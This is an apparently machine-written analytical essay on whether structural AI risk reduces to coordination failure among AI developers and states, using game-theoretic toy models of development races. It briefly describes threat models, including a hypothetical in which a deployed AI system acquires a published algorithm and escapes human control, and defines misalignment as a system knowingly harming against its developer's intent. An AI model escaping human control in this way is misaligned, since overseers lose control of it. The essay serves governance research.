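# Structural AI risk as coordination failure among many actors

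## Structural risk and the counting of actors

Structural risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is risk that arises from the incentives and environment in which people, companies and governments make decisions about AI, and that would remain largely unchanged if any one of them behaved differently. The usual example is a race between companies developing AI. Each company fears that a rival will release first, so all of them test their systems less than they would like. No company intends harm, and every system may work as designed. If one company slowed down on its own, it would fall behind its rivals, and the danger to everyone else would stay about the same.

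The idea of structural risk belongs to AI governance, the field that studies how laws, agreements and institutions can steer AI. Two political scientists gave the best-known statement of it in 2019. A year later, two computer scientists proposed sorting AI risks by how many people and how many AI systems are involved. Together, the two ideas suggest that structural risks are just failures of coordination among many parties. If so, agreement among those parties would solve them. Otherwise, some structural risks will survive any amount of agreement, and people who work on treaties and industry pledges will miss them.

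### Accident, misuse and structure

Before 2019, most discussions of AI risk divided it into misuse and accident. Misuse covered people who use AI to do harm, for instance by forging a video to disrupt an election. Accident covered systems that behave in ways nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road and hits someone. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories direct attention to the last step in a chain of causes, either the person who misused the tool or the system that failed. The chain often starts much earlier, and many of the chances to intervene come before the last step.

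The First World War is a possible historical illustration of structural risk. On one prominent reading of its origins, European railways helped cause it. Timetables interlocked so tightly that a state had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which left little room to wait. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered. But if the reading is even partly right, a technology that worked as intended, and that nobody misused, contributed to a catastrophe.

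The structural view differs from the misuse and accident views in how much it expects a change in one agent to reduce the risk. Someone who thinks about misuse asks what would have happened if the culprit had lacked the motive or the access. Someone who thinks about accidents asks what would have happened if the engineer had been more careful. Both suppose that such a change would have cut the risk considerably. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that in many situations the level of risk would stay basically the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

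AI can change the structure in which people act. It could unsettle nuclear deterrence by exposing hidden missiles, or favour attackers over defenders in computer networks, which would give states more reason to break into each other's systems first. Outside security, Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention monopoly (if AI gives large firms a growing advantage), the replacement of workers by machines, and the loss of privacy as personal data become easier to collect and sell. Existing structures also shape AI, as when engineers at Uber, under pressure from the market and management, switched off an emergency brake before a fatal crash in 2018. Similarly, Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, expected the United States to turn to autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage by operating at machine speed.

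This list is more mixed than the race example suggests. Two states that keep breaking into each other's networks might both prefer a truce, while a monopolist has no wish for a different outcome.

Still, Zwetsloot and Dafoe end the article by concluding that many of these problems call for collective action. They find encouragement in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. They write that structural risks are also collective risks, so even competitors stand to gain from dealing with them together. This goes well beyond the counterfactual they began with. Even if no single party can lower a risk alone, it doesn't follow that all the parties together could, let alone that they would want to.

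### A category or a perspective

Other writers soon took up the idea, though not always in the same sense. Later the same year, *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues* (2019) used the term "systemic risks" for harms that cannot be traced to individual actions, and counted the international AI race as one of them. The most careful definition from inside a company is in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach to severe harm from AI. Dafoe was also working there by then. The paper lists structural risks alongside misuse, mistakes and misalignment (a system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent). It defines structural risks as harms that arise from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, and that nobody could have prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour, one system's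 alignment or one system's safety controls.

The definition now includes multiple actors, but not all of the examples fit it. Shah and colleagues list AI companions that draw people away from human relationships, and a fading sense of achievement as machines take over more of our work. Someone who stops using an AI companion avoids at least that part of the harm without anyone else's cooperation. They also trace structural risks partly to "individual human proclivities", which is hard to read as a matter of many actors. However, they warn that their four risk areas overlap and leave gaps, and they do not offer them as a strict classification.

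This looseness prompted a dispute over whether "structural" names a set of risks at all. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, argued that it is primarily a perspective that can be applied to any risk. Suppose researchers release a language model because publication earns them a reputation, and somebody then uses it to mass-produce false news. The last step involves malice and the earlier one an incentive problem, so calling the whole case "misuse" or "structural" leaves out one of the causes. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of the danger from AI is structural, only how much structural causes matter in a given case, or how much changing incentives would help compared with other measures.

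Clarke and Whittlestone did think that the structural perspective draws attention to two groups of risk: AI risks with structural causes, and risks that do not look like AI risks but that AI makes worse, such as a dangerous biotechnology that arrives sooner because of AI. They also accepted that one could define a category of risks in which structural causes are especially important, provided one said so and accepted that its boundaries would be vague. Clarke later became less favorable even to that idea, writing in a comment that when things go wrong, the reason is often a complicated mixture of malice, incompetence and incentives, and that sorting cases by whichever is "mostly" responsible adds more confusion than it removes.

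In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the machine learning researcher David Krueger argued that the large majority of existential risk from AI ("x-risk", chiefly the risk of human extinction) is structural, as climate change is. Krueger objected that "accident" makes a disaster sound unforeseeable and excuses the people who built the system, and that "misuse" suggests a villain when almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Krueger instead expects people to act out of ordinary selfishness, accepting some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

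In a reply to Krueger's post, Rohin Shah, who would later lead the DeepMind paper, thought that "accident" does assign blame, as when people discuss Boeing's 737 MAX crashes, and that "structural" is the word that suggests no person or organisation was at fault. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who also replied, defended the distinction between a system that kills people against the wishes of whoever switched it on and one that does what its operators wanted. But he agreed that accident and misuse do not cover everything. If two countries fight a war with advanced AI on both sides and humanity dies in the crossfire, neither category fits well.

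Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, made the most determined attempt to turn the perspective back into a classification. Kilian distinguishes cases where a social structure comes first (the habit of publishing software openly, which spreads unsafe models), cases where an AI system comes first (recommendation algorithms that shift political opinion), and feedback loops, such as a commercial race that draws in governments, whose spending then speeds up the race. Kilian concedes that it can be hard to tell which came first, and that framing structural risk as a perspective can be clearer, which is close to Clarke and Whittlestone's starting point.

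More recent surveys also differ on where coordination belongs. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) includes a class of "systemic" risks, but lists races, corporate indifference and coordination failures separately as "amplifiers" that make every kind of risk worse. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, has separate entries for competitive dynamics and for risks from many interacting agents, though one comment in it describes multi-agent systems as more a catalyst of other risks than a risk of their own.

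The dispute matters here because asking whether all structural risks are coordination failures assumes that some risks are structural and others are not, and a perspective does not divide risks in this way. The counterfactual about one agent still gives a usable test. Given a described set of actors, a risk counts as structural if it would stay largely the same when one of them behaved differently. The word "largely" makes the boundary vague, which seems tolerable. The bigger problem is that the result depends on what counts as one actor, since a company of ten thousand people can be counted as one actor or as ten thousand.

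### Counting people and systems

Krueger had already worked on that problem. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) survey technical research that might lower the chance of human extinction. To organise it, they describe the relation between people and AI as delegation, in which people hand tasks to machines. They then distinguish four cases by whether one or many people delegate to one or many AI systems, listing the number of people first. Everyday examples of all four cases are easy to find.

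| Delegation | Everyday example | Who may fail to coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Single/single | One person asks one AI assistant to draft a letter | Nobody |
| Single/multi | A warehouse owner runs a fleet of robots | The robots |
| Multi/single | The tenants of a building share one automatic heating controller | The tenants |
| Multi/multi | Thousands of drivers follow various navigation apps down the same side street | The drivers and the apps |

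Critch and Krueger define a single stakeholder as either one human being or one institution that is aligned and organised enough internally for an AI system to model it as one human being. A well-run company can therefore count as one stakeholder, and so, presumably, can a ministry or a state. Critch and Krueger do not specify when an institution meets this standard. They count two AI systems as separate if plenty of information flows within each and comparatively little flows between them. Both counts depend on how closely an actor's parts are integrated, so counting actors partly measures coordination even before risk is considered.

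The number of stakeholders can change while the people stay the same. In Critch and Krueger's example, the founders of an AI project act as one stakeholder until the system works, then become several when they discover that they disagree about what to do with it. By the same reasoning, rival companies bound by an agreement they could enforce would begin to look like a single stakeholder.

The founders' quarrel is one of four routes by which Critch and Krueger expect simple cases to turn into complicated ones. The other three are that outsiders will want to own or share control of any system powerful enough to affect them, that its creators can make money by selling copies, and that competing research groups will try to build their own once they see what is possible. Their multiplicity thesis is that soon after one stakeholder can delegate effectively to one powerful AI system, there will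 likely be incentives for more stakeholders to get involved, for more such systems to appear, or for both. They offer no formal proof, but the industry has so far developed as they predicted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes general-purpose AI development spread across several countries, with governments increasingly treating it as economically and strategically important.

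The thesis is awkward for safety research because a method that makes one system serve one person reliably is valuable and will therefore spread, perhaps before anyone understands how large numbers of such systems behave together. Critch and Krueger do not predict how well people would cope, but they cite both hopeful and discouraging precedents. The hopeful ones are the Montreal Protocol, which came only fourteen years after scientists discovered the damage to the ozone layer, and the loosely organised engineers who wrote the internet's technical standards. The discouraging ones are the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the trading algorithms of competing firms interacted and sent the US stock market into a sudden plunge, and the First World War, in which tactics lagged behind the machine gun. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had used the same war and the same treaty a year earlier, so a reader might take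 the two frameworks for the same idea in different terms.

Critch later moved somewhat away from simply counting actors. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) first classifies risks by whether a unified group is accountable for the technology.

### The reduction claim

None of these works quite equates structural risk with failed coordination. The nearest link is a footnote in which Shah and colleagues, citing Critch and Krueger, remark that most harms from failures of "multi-multi alignment" would be primarily structural risks, as they use the term. Even if most failures among many actors are structural, plenty of structural risks could have some other source. To argue that structural risks stem from failed coordination, one has to rely on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's closing thought about mutual gains.

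Together, the two steps give the reduction claim that structural risks are the cases in which many stakeholders coordinate poorly. Here, an outcome is a coordination failure if every actor in a stated group prefers another outcome they could reach by acting together. A group's coordination capacity is its ability to reach, verify and enforce agreements that its members prefer to acting separately. More precisely, the claim is that an AI risk is structural if and only if it is a coordination failure among several stakeholders who lack the coordination capacity to escape it.

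The reduction claim is appealing because it replaces a loose category, "harm that is mostly due to incentives", with answerable questions about who the parties are, which outcome they would all prefer, and what stops them from getting it. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools available to AI agents, describes the structural risks of such agents as mostly theoretical so far. With the loose category, it is difficult to say what evidence would show that this had changed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that new norms need a common definition of the problem, consensus on where to draw the lines, technical means to monitor them and political means to punish those who cross them. An investigator could use this list as a checklist for five AI companies or two governments and find out which part is missing.

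If structural AI risk is a coordination failure, coordination would be the remedy. The parties would find it fairly easy to accept because they already want a way out. They need assurance that the others will keep to the agreement, but they do not need to be persuaded to make a sacrifice.

The claim that structural risk is a coordination failure becomes true but empty if poor coordination is inferred from the harm itself, or if the group includes everyone who suffers. The count of stakeholders already depends on how well people coordinate, so if coordination were also inferred from harm, any bad result could be counted as a failure to act as one. An observer therefore has to be able to assess coordination capacity before the harm occurs. Similarly, if the group were all of humanity, which would prefer to avoid any catastrophe, every catastrophe would be a coordination failure, including those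 that a few contented companies brought about. The group therefore has to be limited to the stakeholders, meaning the people and institutions that delegate tasks to AI. Anyone else who bears a harm is an outsider.

With these restrictions the claim can fail, and the strongest evidence against it would be a risk that no single actor could remove and that the actors as a group did not want to remove. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to firms that put speed first, a problem that an agreement could solve. But it also notes that many harms from AI fall on third parties, so companies have too little reason to prevent them. Economists call such harms externalities, meaning effects of a decision on people who have no part in it. Perfect trust among the companies would not by itself give them a reason to care about these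 harms. Krueger's comparison with climate change includes both problems, and Krueger explicitly mentions externalities.

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), competitive pressure becomes a collective-action problem only under some conditions, and liability or the commercial value of reliable products can change the result. Anyone who calls a particular race a coordination failure therefore has to show that all the racers would prefer to slow down.

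The "only if" half matters most for policy, but the "if" half is vulnerable too. Critch and Krueger provide a counterexample in which one group deploys a powerful system that lacks some crucial ability. Around the same time, a second group publishes an algorithm, the system acquires it, and the combination escapes human control. They present this as a failure of coordination between the two groups, and it is one. Yet the second group could have prevented the escape on its own by not publishing the algorithm. By Zwetsloot and Dafoe's standard, the risk was therefore not structural, unless a third group was about to publish the same thing.

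## A test that separates failed coordination from bad incentives

Part of the reduction claim is true by definition, so no evidence about AI could count against that part. If a risk comes from one actor alone, it would change if that actor behaved differently, so it is not structural. This means every structural risk involves at least two actors. On Critch and Krueger's definition of a stakeholder, companies that coordinated perfectly would count as one stakeholder, so any group that counts as several must be imperfectly coordinated. Structural risks therefore arise among multiple, imperfectly coordinated stakeholders.

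Actors can be "uncoordinated" in the weak sense that they don't act as one, or in the stronger sense that they are missing an outcome they would all prefer. Two restaurants with different owners that both play loud music at night are uncoordinated in the weak sense. But if both owners like the noise and the customers it brings, there is no agreement to change it that both would prefer. The neighbours would lose just as much sleep if one person owned both restaurants. The argument from definitions shows only that structural risks involve actors who are uncoordinated in the weak sense. The reduction claim requires that they are also uncoordinated in the stronger sense.

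To test the stronger claim, an investigator first has to fix the list of actors, for instance as everyone who can independently decide to release a powerful system. The list stays the same whatever agreements these actors sign, so rival companies bound by a treaty count as several actors who coordinate well rather than as one actor. Fixing the list doesn't settle when an institution should count as one person, but it prevents the answer to that question from determining the result in advance. The investigator then has to measure how well the actors coordinate.

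### What coordination takes

Actors who want to reach a joint outcome need shared information, verification, enforcement and sometimes side payments. An investigator can look for each of these before anything goes wrong.

Information comes first because actors can't avoid a danger together if they don't know about it. In Critch and Krueger's example, two groups' separate products combine into a system beyond human control. Either group might gladly have waited if it had known what the other was about to publish. As a remedy, Critch and Krueger propose a respected assessment of what publicly available algorithms and hardware could do in combination. Actors also need to know what the others want. Two companies that would both like to slow down may each believe the other is determined to race.

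Whether cooperation holds depends partly on how quickly each actor can verify that the others are keeping their word. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster may strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. In one version, a firm can see its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a system, some time after building it. A firm that breaks a joint slowdown can then race undetected during that delay and build a lasting lead. When the danger is moderate, the slowdown holds only up to a certain length of delay, beyond which a firm gains by cheating. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

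Inspection can also make a state less secure. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues against a race between states to build superintelligence, draws on work by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman on why arms control is rare. Monitoring has to show that a state is complying without exposing its other military secrets. When no method does both, states may prefer an arms race to arms control.

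Enforcement lowers the payoff from cheating. A fine, a forfeited deposit or a ruined reputation can make an actor keep a promise it would otherwise break. *The Manhattan Trap* distinguishes this from verification, which doesn't change the payoffs and only lets the other actors respond in time. It also argues that no realistic commitment between states is likely to outweigh a threat to their survival.

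Side payments matter when a deal would leave someone worse off. A company in the lead gives up more by stopping than a company far behind, so the others may have to compensate it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) studies a version of this in which rivals agree beforehand that the winner of the race will share its prize. The larger the loser's share, the less reason anyone has to rush.

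Faster monitoring doesn't always help firms stop racing. In an earlier model, from *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each firm fears that its rival may be a type that never stops, whatever the danger. If trust is low enough, both firms race until disaster strikes. If trust is middling, they may stop at once or never stop, and faster monitoring can at first make stopping harder, because each firm would rather wait the short time it takes to see whether its rival has stopped than stop first. An early stop becomes stable again only when monitoring is faster still.

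Nothing in this list of ingredients refers to harm or to outsiders. A group can have all of them and use them to do damage, so the reduction claim is now open to counterexamples.

### Temptation and mistrust

Actors can fail to reach an outcome they all prefer because each is tempted to cheat, or because none is sure the others will cooperate. Game theorists have a standard game for each problem.

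In a prisoner's dilemma, each player is tempted to make a choice that leaves both worse off if both make it. Suppose two labs can each develop their next system carefully or fast. If both are careful, each gets a payoff of 6. If both are fast, each gets 3. If only one is fast, it gets 8 and the careful lab gets 1. A lab facing a careful rival does better by going fast (8 instead of 6), and so does a lab facing a fast rival (3 instead of 1). Going fast is a dominant strategy because it has the higher payoff whatever the other lab does. Both labs go fast and get 3 each, although they could have had 6 each if both had been careful. This outcome is an equilibrium because neither lab can gain by changing its own choice alone.

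If the payoff for going fast alone drops from 8 to 5, a lab with a careful rival now prefers to be careful (6 against 5), while a lab with a fast rival still prefers to be fast (3 against 1). This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt after a story in which hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Each actor will cooperate if it is sure enough that the others will. In one equilibrium both labs are careful, and in another both are fast. Both labs prefer the careful equilibrium, but they may not reach it. In *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), most pairings of simulated players in a stag hunt settled on the stag, but AI agents paired with each other settled on the hare.

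How sure a lab must be that its rival will be careful depends on the payoffs. If it thinks the rival will be careful with probability p, its expected payoff is 6p + 1(1 − p) from being careful and 5p + 3(1 − p) from going fast, so being careful is better if p is above two-thirds. *The Manhattan Trap* uses an assurance game for superintelligence whose payoffs favor cooperation more. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and the other state gets 0. (The printed table appears to give the 2 to the state that holds back, but the paper's argument works only if the racer gets it.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. The paper therefore concludes that verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

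Reassurance isn't enough to solve the prisoner's dilemma, because a lab that was certain its rival would be careful would still go fast. A penalty of more than 2 on going fast would remove the temptation in the example above, whichever choice the rival made. Repetition can also help. Suppose the labs play repeatedly, see each other's choices, and go fast forever once either has cheated. A lab that cheats then earns 8 once and 3 in every later round, instead of 6 each time. Cheating leaves a lab no better off as long as it gives the next round at least 40% of the weight it gives the present one. But if each lab expects the other to go fast forever, going fast is still its best choice, so the problem is now mistrust instead of temptation.

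People who favour racing and people who oppose it often disagree about what kind of game the race is. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says the case for racing assumes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best to race whatever the other does. It disputes that assumption because of the risks of racing. *The Manhattan Trap* likewise holds that those risks make the race an assurance game.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that the answer depends on how dangerous the race is. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β. The speed of safety research, g, is measured as a fraction of a firm's maximum development speed. They measure the danger of racing by the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would cause the same loss as racing does.

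- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and joint restraint cannot last. If the firms start level with safety research, both of them earn more by racing together than by keeping pace with it.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and restraint are both equilibria, and both firms prefer restraint. This is an assurance game.
- Above (1 − g)α, restraint remains an equilibrium but all-out racing does not, because a leading firm would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival never did.

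One of their examples sets α at 2, β at 1, g at one-half and the hazard at 0.9, which is inside the middle range of 0.5 to 1. Their formulas give each firm about 0.40 per unit of initial profit if both keep pace with safety research from a level start, and 0.345 if both race. A firm with a small lead gets 0.340 if it slows down and its rival never does. This is slightly less than it would get by racing, so it races.

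*Racing to Ruin* opens with a remark that seems to place the industry in the middle range. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh take this to mean that each firm would slow down if its rivals did. If the two men meant what they said, their companies do not prefer the race to a joint pause. They could still be in either an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, because a lab in a prisoner's dilemma would also choose a binding pause for everyone over a race. The difference would show only if one company could cheat undetected.

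Their remark is also weak evidence about companies whose leaders were not on the stage. If the danger to a company's own profits is small, the company may want the race, and then neither temptation nor mistrust explains why the race happens.

### The joint-actor test

The joint-actor test is whether a harm would disappear if the actors who cause it chose together to maximise their combined payoff, assuming they trust one another completely, can enforce any promise and can compensate anyone who loses. If the harm would disappear, they cause it because they fail to coordinate. If it would remain, the fault lies in their incentives, because what benefits them differs from what is good for everyone.

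The same idea can divide a loss into parts. Let W be the welfare of everyone, actors and outsiders together. Let E be the equilibrium that the actors reach separately, J the outcome they would choose jointly, and S the social optimum, which is the outcome with the highest W. Then

W(S) − W(E) = [W(S) − W(J)] + [W(J) − W(E)].

The equation holds because W(J) cancels on the right side. The left side is the total loss compared with the best possible outcome. W(S) − W(J) is the loss from bad incentives, which would remain even if the actors coordinated perfectly. W(J) − W(E) is the loss from failed coordination.

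The loss from bad incentives can never be negative, because no outcome has a higher W than S. Moving from E to J can't make the actors worse off in total, but it may harm outsiders by more than the actors gain, in which case the loss from failed coordination is negative.

With only one actor, E and J are the same, so any loss must come from bad incentives rather than failed coordination. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) contains such a case, in which a single firm decides how much AI to deploy and how much to spend on security. A breach costs outsiders e times what it costs the firm. A planner who counted the outsiders' losses as well would treat a breach as 1 + e times as costly as the firm does, and might deploy no AI at all where the firm would still deploy some.

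### Three games between two labs

Three small fictional games, with made-up numbers, illustrate how the parts can combine. Each has two labs and a group of outsiders, who lose 5 for every lab that makes the harmful choice. The outcome in which the labs choose differently has a mirror image with their roles swapped.

| Game | Choices | Labs' payoffs | Labs' total | Outsiders | Everyone (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
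| 1 | Careful / careful | 6, 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 1 | Fast / careful | 8, 1 | 9 | −5 | 4 |
| 1 | Fast / fast | 3, 3 | 6 | −10 | −4 |
| 2 | Careful / careful | 6, 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 2 | Fast / careful | 9, 4 | 13 | −5 | 8 |
| 2 | Fast / fast | 7, 7 | 14 | −10 | 4 |
| 3 | Disclose / disclose | 4, 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 3 | Disclose / silent | 6, 1 | 7 | −5 | 2 |
| 3 | Silent / silent | 5, 5 | 10 | −10 | 0 |

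**Game 1** is the earlier prisoner's dilemma with outsiders added. Both labs go fast, and W is −4. Acting together, they would choose care, because it brings them 12 in total instead of 6. Care is also best for everyone, so J and S are the same. The loss is 12 − (−4) = 16. All of it comes from failed coordination rather than bad incentives, so the reduction claim is right about this game.

However, the labs would get only 6 of the 16, and the other 10 would go to outsiders who no longer suffer the harm. If inspections and penalties cost the labs more than 6, they would rather keep racing, even though an agreement would be worth up to 16 to everyone together. So outsiders can have good reason to help pay for an agreement that the labs already want.

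**Game 2** looks like the same race from outside. Going fast is again the dominant strategy, since 9 beats 6 and 7 beats 4, and the outsiders again lose 10. But both labs prefer this outcome to the careful one. If they merged, they would still go fast, because that earns them 14 together and being careful would earn only 12. E and J are therefore the same, and S is still the careful outcome. The entire loss of 12 − 4 = 8 comes from bad incentives.

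The race in Game 2 is still structural. If one lab became careful, the other would stay fast and half the harm would remain. With ten such labs, nine-tenths would remain. But there is no failed agreement to repair, unless the outsiders count as actors. A penalty on going fast would make both labs careful if it were more than 2 in Game 1 or more than 3 in Game 2. The labs in Game 1 would agree to the penalty, but in Game 2 somebody would have to impose it on them.

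Fudenberg and Koh's firms are in this position when the hazard is low and they discount the future heavily enough. Racing together then brings them more total profit than any other course, so a perfect cartel would race as well. The only disaster losses in their model are the firms' lost profits, so harm to anyone else is an outside loss, like the 10 in Game 2. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to hold back if they took social losses into account.

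In **Game 3**, each lab has found a dangerous flaw in its systems and can disclose it or stay silent. If only one lab discloses, its openness wins customers and it gets 6, while the silent lab gets 1. If both disclose, neither gains an edge and both pay for repairs, so each gets 4. If both stay silent, they avoid that expense and each gets 5. Disclosure is the dominant strategy (4 beats 1, and 6 beats 5), so competition makes both labs disclose, and W is 8. No other outcome is better for everyone, so there is no loss.

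The labs, however, would like to agree on silence, which would raise their total from 8 to 10. The outsiders would lose 10, and W would fall to 0. The loss from bad incentives is 8 − 0 = 8 and the loss from failed coordination is 0 − 8 = −8, for a total of 0. Bad incentives do no harm here only because the labs fail to coordinate, so giving the labs better ways to verify and enforce their agreements would cause the harm.

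Real cases are likely to be mixed, and an extension of Tan's model can show one. Two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work that people can. Deployment costs I and yields a prize worth V with probability π. Otherwise it fails and each player loses D, whoever deployed, so D doesn't affect a player's choice between leading and following. If the winner takes everything, each player deploys as soon as V reaches I/π. Tan compares this with a "social planner", who waits until V reaches (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π.

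This planner adds up only the two players' payoffs. In the terms used here, Tan has calculated J and treated it as S. The result therefore leaves out harm to outsiders, and the whole gap looks like failed coordination. If outsiders lose H when deployment fails, the social threshold becomes (I + (1 − π)(2D + H))/π. With a 90% chance of success, a cost of 9, a loss of 45 for each player and a loss of 900 for everyone else, racing players deploy once the prize is worth 10. Players who coordinated perfectly would wait until it was worth 20, and a planner who counted everyone would wait until it was worth 120. Perfect agreement between the players would close only a small part of the gap here.

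Sharing the prize has the same limit. In Tan's formula, promising the loser a quarter of the prize raises the racing threshold from 10 to 20, which is the threshold the players would choose together. They have no reason of their own to raise it further.

### Dasdan's five conditions and the price of anarchy

The nearest thing to this test in recent work on AI is a list of five conditions in Dasdan (2025), *The Tragedy of Productivity*. Dasdan compares the race to build AI with the long working hours that have survived huge gains in productivity, and calls both of them "structural tragedies". A situation is a structural tragedy if and only if

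1. several independent actors each control their own choices;
2. each can either hold back or seek an advantage, and seeking an advantage harms the others;
3. seeking an advantage pays better whatever the others do;
4. every actor would prefer that all hold back rather than that all seek an advantage (Dasdan calls this Pareto-inefficiency);
5. structural barriers, such as the lack of a central authority or of any way to verify compliance, keep an agreement from lasting.

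Game 1 meets the first four conditions, and meets the fifth if the labs can't enforce a deal. Without the third condition, as Dasdan notes, mutual restraint can also be an equilibrium, as in an assurance game. Yet Dasdan's list of tragedies includes bank runs, on the grounds that each depositor gains by withdrawing whatever the others do. A depositor who is sure that the others will leave their money in the bank has no reason to rush to withdraw. A bank run is therefore an assurance game, and deposit insurance works by making depositors sure that the others will stay.

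Game 2 fails the fourth condition, since each lab gets 7 when both are fast and only 6 when both are careful. Dasdan says the outcome in such cases is efficient and there is no tragedy. That is true for the two labs, but it leaves out the outsiders, who lose 10. Dasdan also combines the strengths of the five conditions into a Tragedy Index, on which AI governance scores 3,981 and climate change 1,000. The index is a root of the product of the five strengths, so it is zero whenever one condition is absent, and Game 2 would score zero however much the outsiders lost.

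Game 3, by contrast, meets the first four conditions if silence counts as "holding back" and disclosure as "seeking an advantage". If the labs also cannot enforce a pact of silence, perhaps because antitrust law forbids it, Game 3 counts as a structural tragedy. It is a tragedy for the labs, but everyone else is better off because it persists.

Dasdan acknowledges that the fourth condition is the doubtful one for AI, because a company that expects to win the race may prefer racing to a joint slowdown. Dasdan replies that a catastrophe would not spare the winner, that nobody knows in advance who will win, and that any lead may be brief. But Dasdan concedes that this defence holds only if the danger is large enough to outweigh the prize and the actors take it into account, and calls the second claim "more tenuous". If the actors ignore the danger, Dasdan argues, they would still prefer to save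 the money they waste competing for staff and computing power. That would be a much smaller coordination failure, and fixing it might not make anyone safer, because labs that stopped bidding against each other for researchers could spend the savings on going faster.

A related measure is the price of anarchy, which the computer scientists Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou introduced in 1999. It is the best total welfare a group could achieve divided by its total welfare in the worst equilibrium. A value of 1 means that the group loses no welfare by acting separately, and higher values mean larger losses. Dasdan proposes using it to measure how severe a tragedy is. The result depends heavily on whose welfare is counted.

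| Game | Price of anarchy, labs only | Price of anarchy, everyone | Loss, W(S) − W(E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 ÷ 6 = 2 | 12 ÷ (−4), no clear meaning | 16 |
| 2 | 14 ÷ 14 = 1 | 12 ÷ 4 = 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25 | 8 ÷ 8 = 1 | 0 |

Game 2 looks perfect if only the labs count, but it is seriously wasteful if everyone does. Game 3 looks slightly wasteful when counting only the labs and is perfect when counting everyone. But the ratio for everyone in Game 2 doesn't show whether the labs need help coordinating or a reason to behave differently. A ratio also stops being meaningful when welfare is zero or negative, which is a problem for a subject that includes catastrophes. Subtracting avoids that problem, and comparing both E and S with J shows which kind of loss it is.

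### What the test needs

The result of the joint-actor test depends on the list of actors. For example, a race between an American and a Chinese company may endanger the people of both countries. If the actors are the companies, most of the harm falls on outsiders, and a deal that suited both companies might leave most of it in place. If the actors are the two governments, and each cares about its own citizens, much of the same harm falls on the actors themselves. The race may therefore be a coordination failure between governments and a case of bad incentives between companies. Both descriptions can be correct. The first points to a treaty as the remedy, and the second to a law that binds the companies. An investigator must not add or remove actors after seeing the result.

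The test also needs payoffs that can be compared and added. *Against racing to AGI* advises readers to put little weight on the numbers in its payoff table beyond their order. The order is enough to tell a prisoner's dilemma from an assurance game and to see that both labs in Game 2 prefer the race, but not to determine whether a gain for one lab outweighs a loss for another, or whether two companies' profits outweigh a small chance of killing many people. In such cases the identity is useful mainly for showing which comparisons matter, and an exact figure for either part of the loss would be false precision.

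Even known payoffs may predict behaviour badly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice immediately brought faster progress and more money, but raised the player's own risk of a setback to as much as 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. People in the 60% and 90% groups chose the unsafe option about equally often. They were more likely to choose it after their opponent had done so, as players do in an assurance game. For real cases it is therefore safer to define E as what the actors actually do, not what a payoff table predicts. In an assurance game this is necessary, because the table allows more than one equilibrium. If the 5 replaces the 8 in Game 1, the loss is 0 if the labs trust each other and 16 if they don't.

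Mistaken beliefs can also make the test misleading. Suppose two labs are in Game 1 but underestimate the danger to themselves and believe they are in Game 2. If asked to choose together, they would choose to go fast. The test would then point to bad incentives, although the labs would have every reason to be careful if they knew the facts. The test is therefore worth running twice, once with the payoffs as the actors see them and once with the actual payoffs. If the results differ, better information might do more good than a treaty or a fine.

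Finally, adding up the actors' payoffs assumes that they can compensate one another. Suppose that a leading lab gets 7 and its rival 3 if both race, and that the leader gets 5 and its rival 9 if both are careful. Their combined payoff is higher if both are careful, 14 rather than 10, but the leader would refuse because it would lose 2. If the rival can pay the leader more than 2 and less than 6, both gain, and the race is a coordination failure that they could escape. If the rival can't pay, because it has no money or because the leader would be giving up military power that no payment could replace, then the leader prefers the race to any agreement the two could reach, and the race is not a coordination failure. An investigator who finds that a joint choice would remove the harm still has to ask who would lose from it and whether anyone could compensate them.

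## Development races

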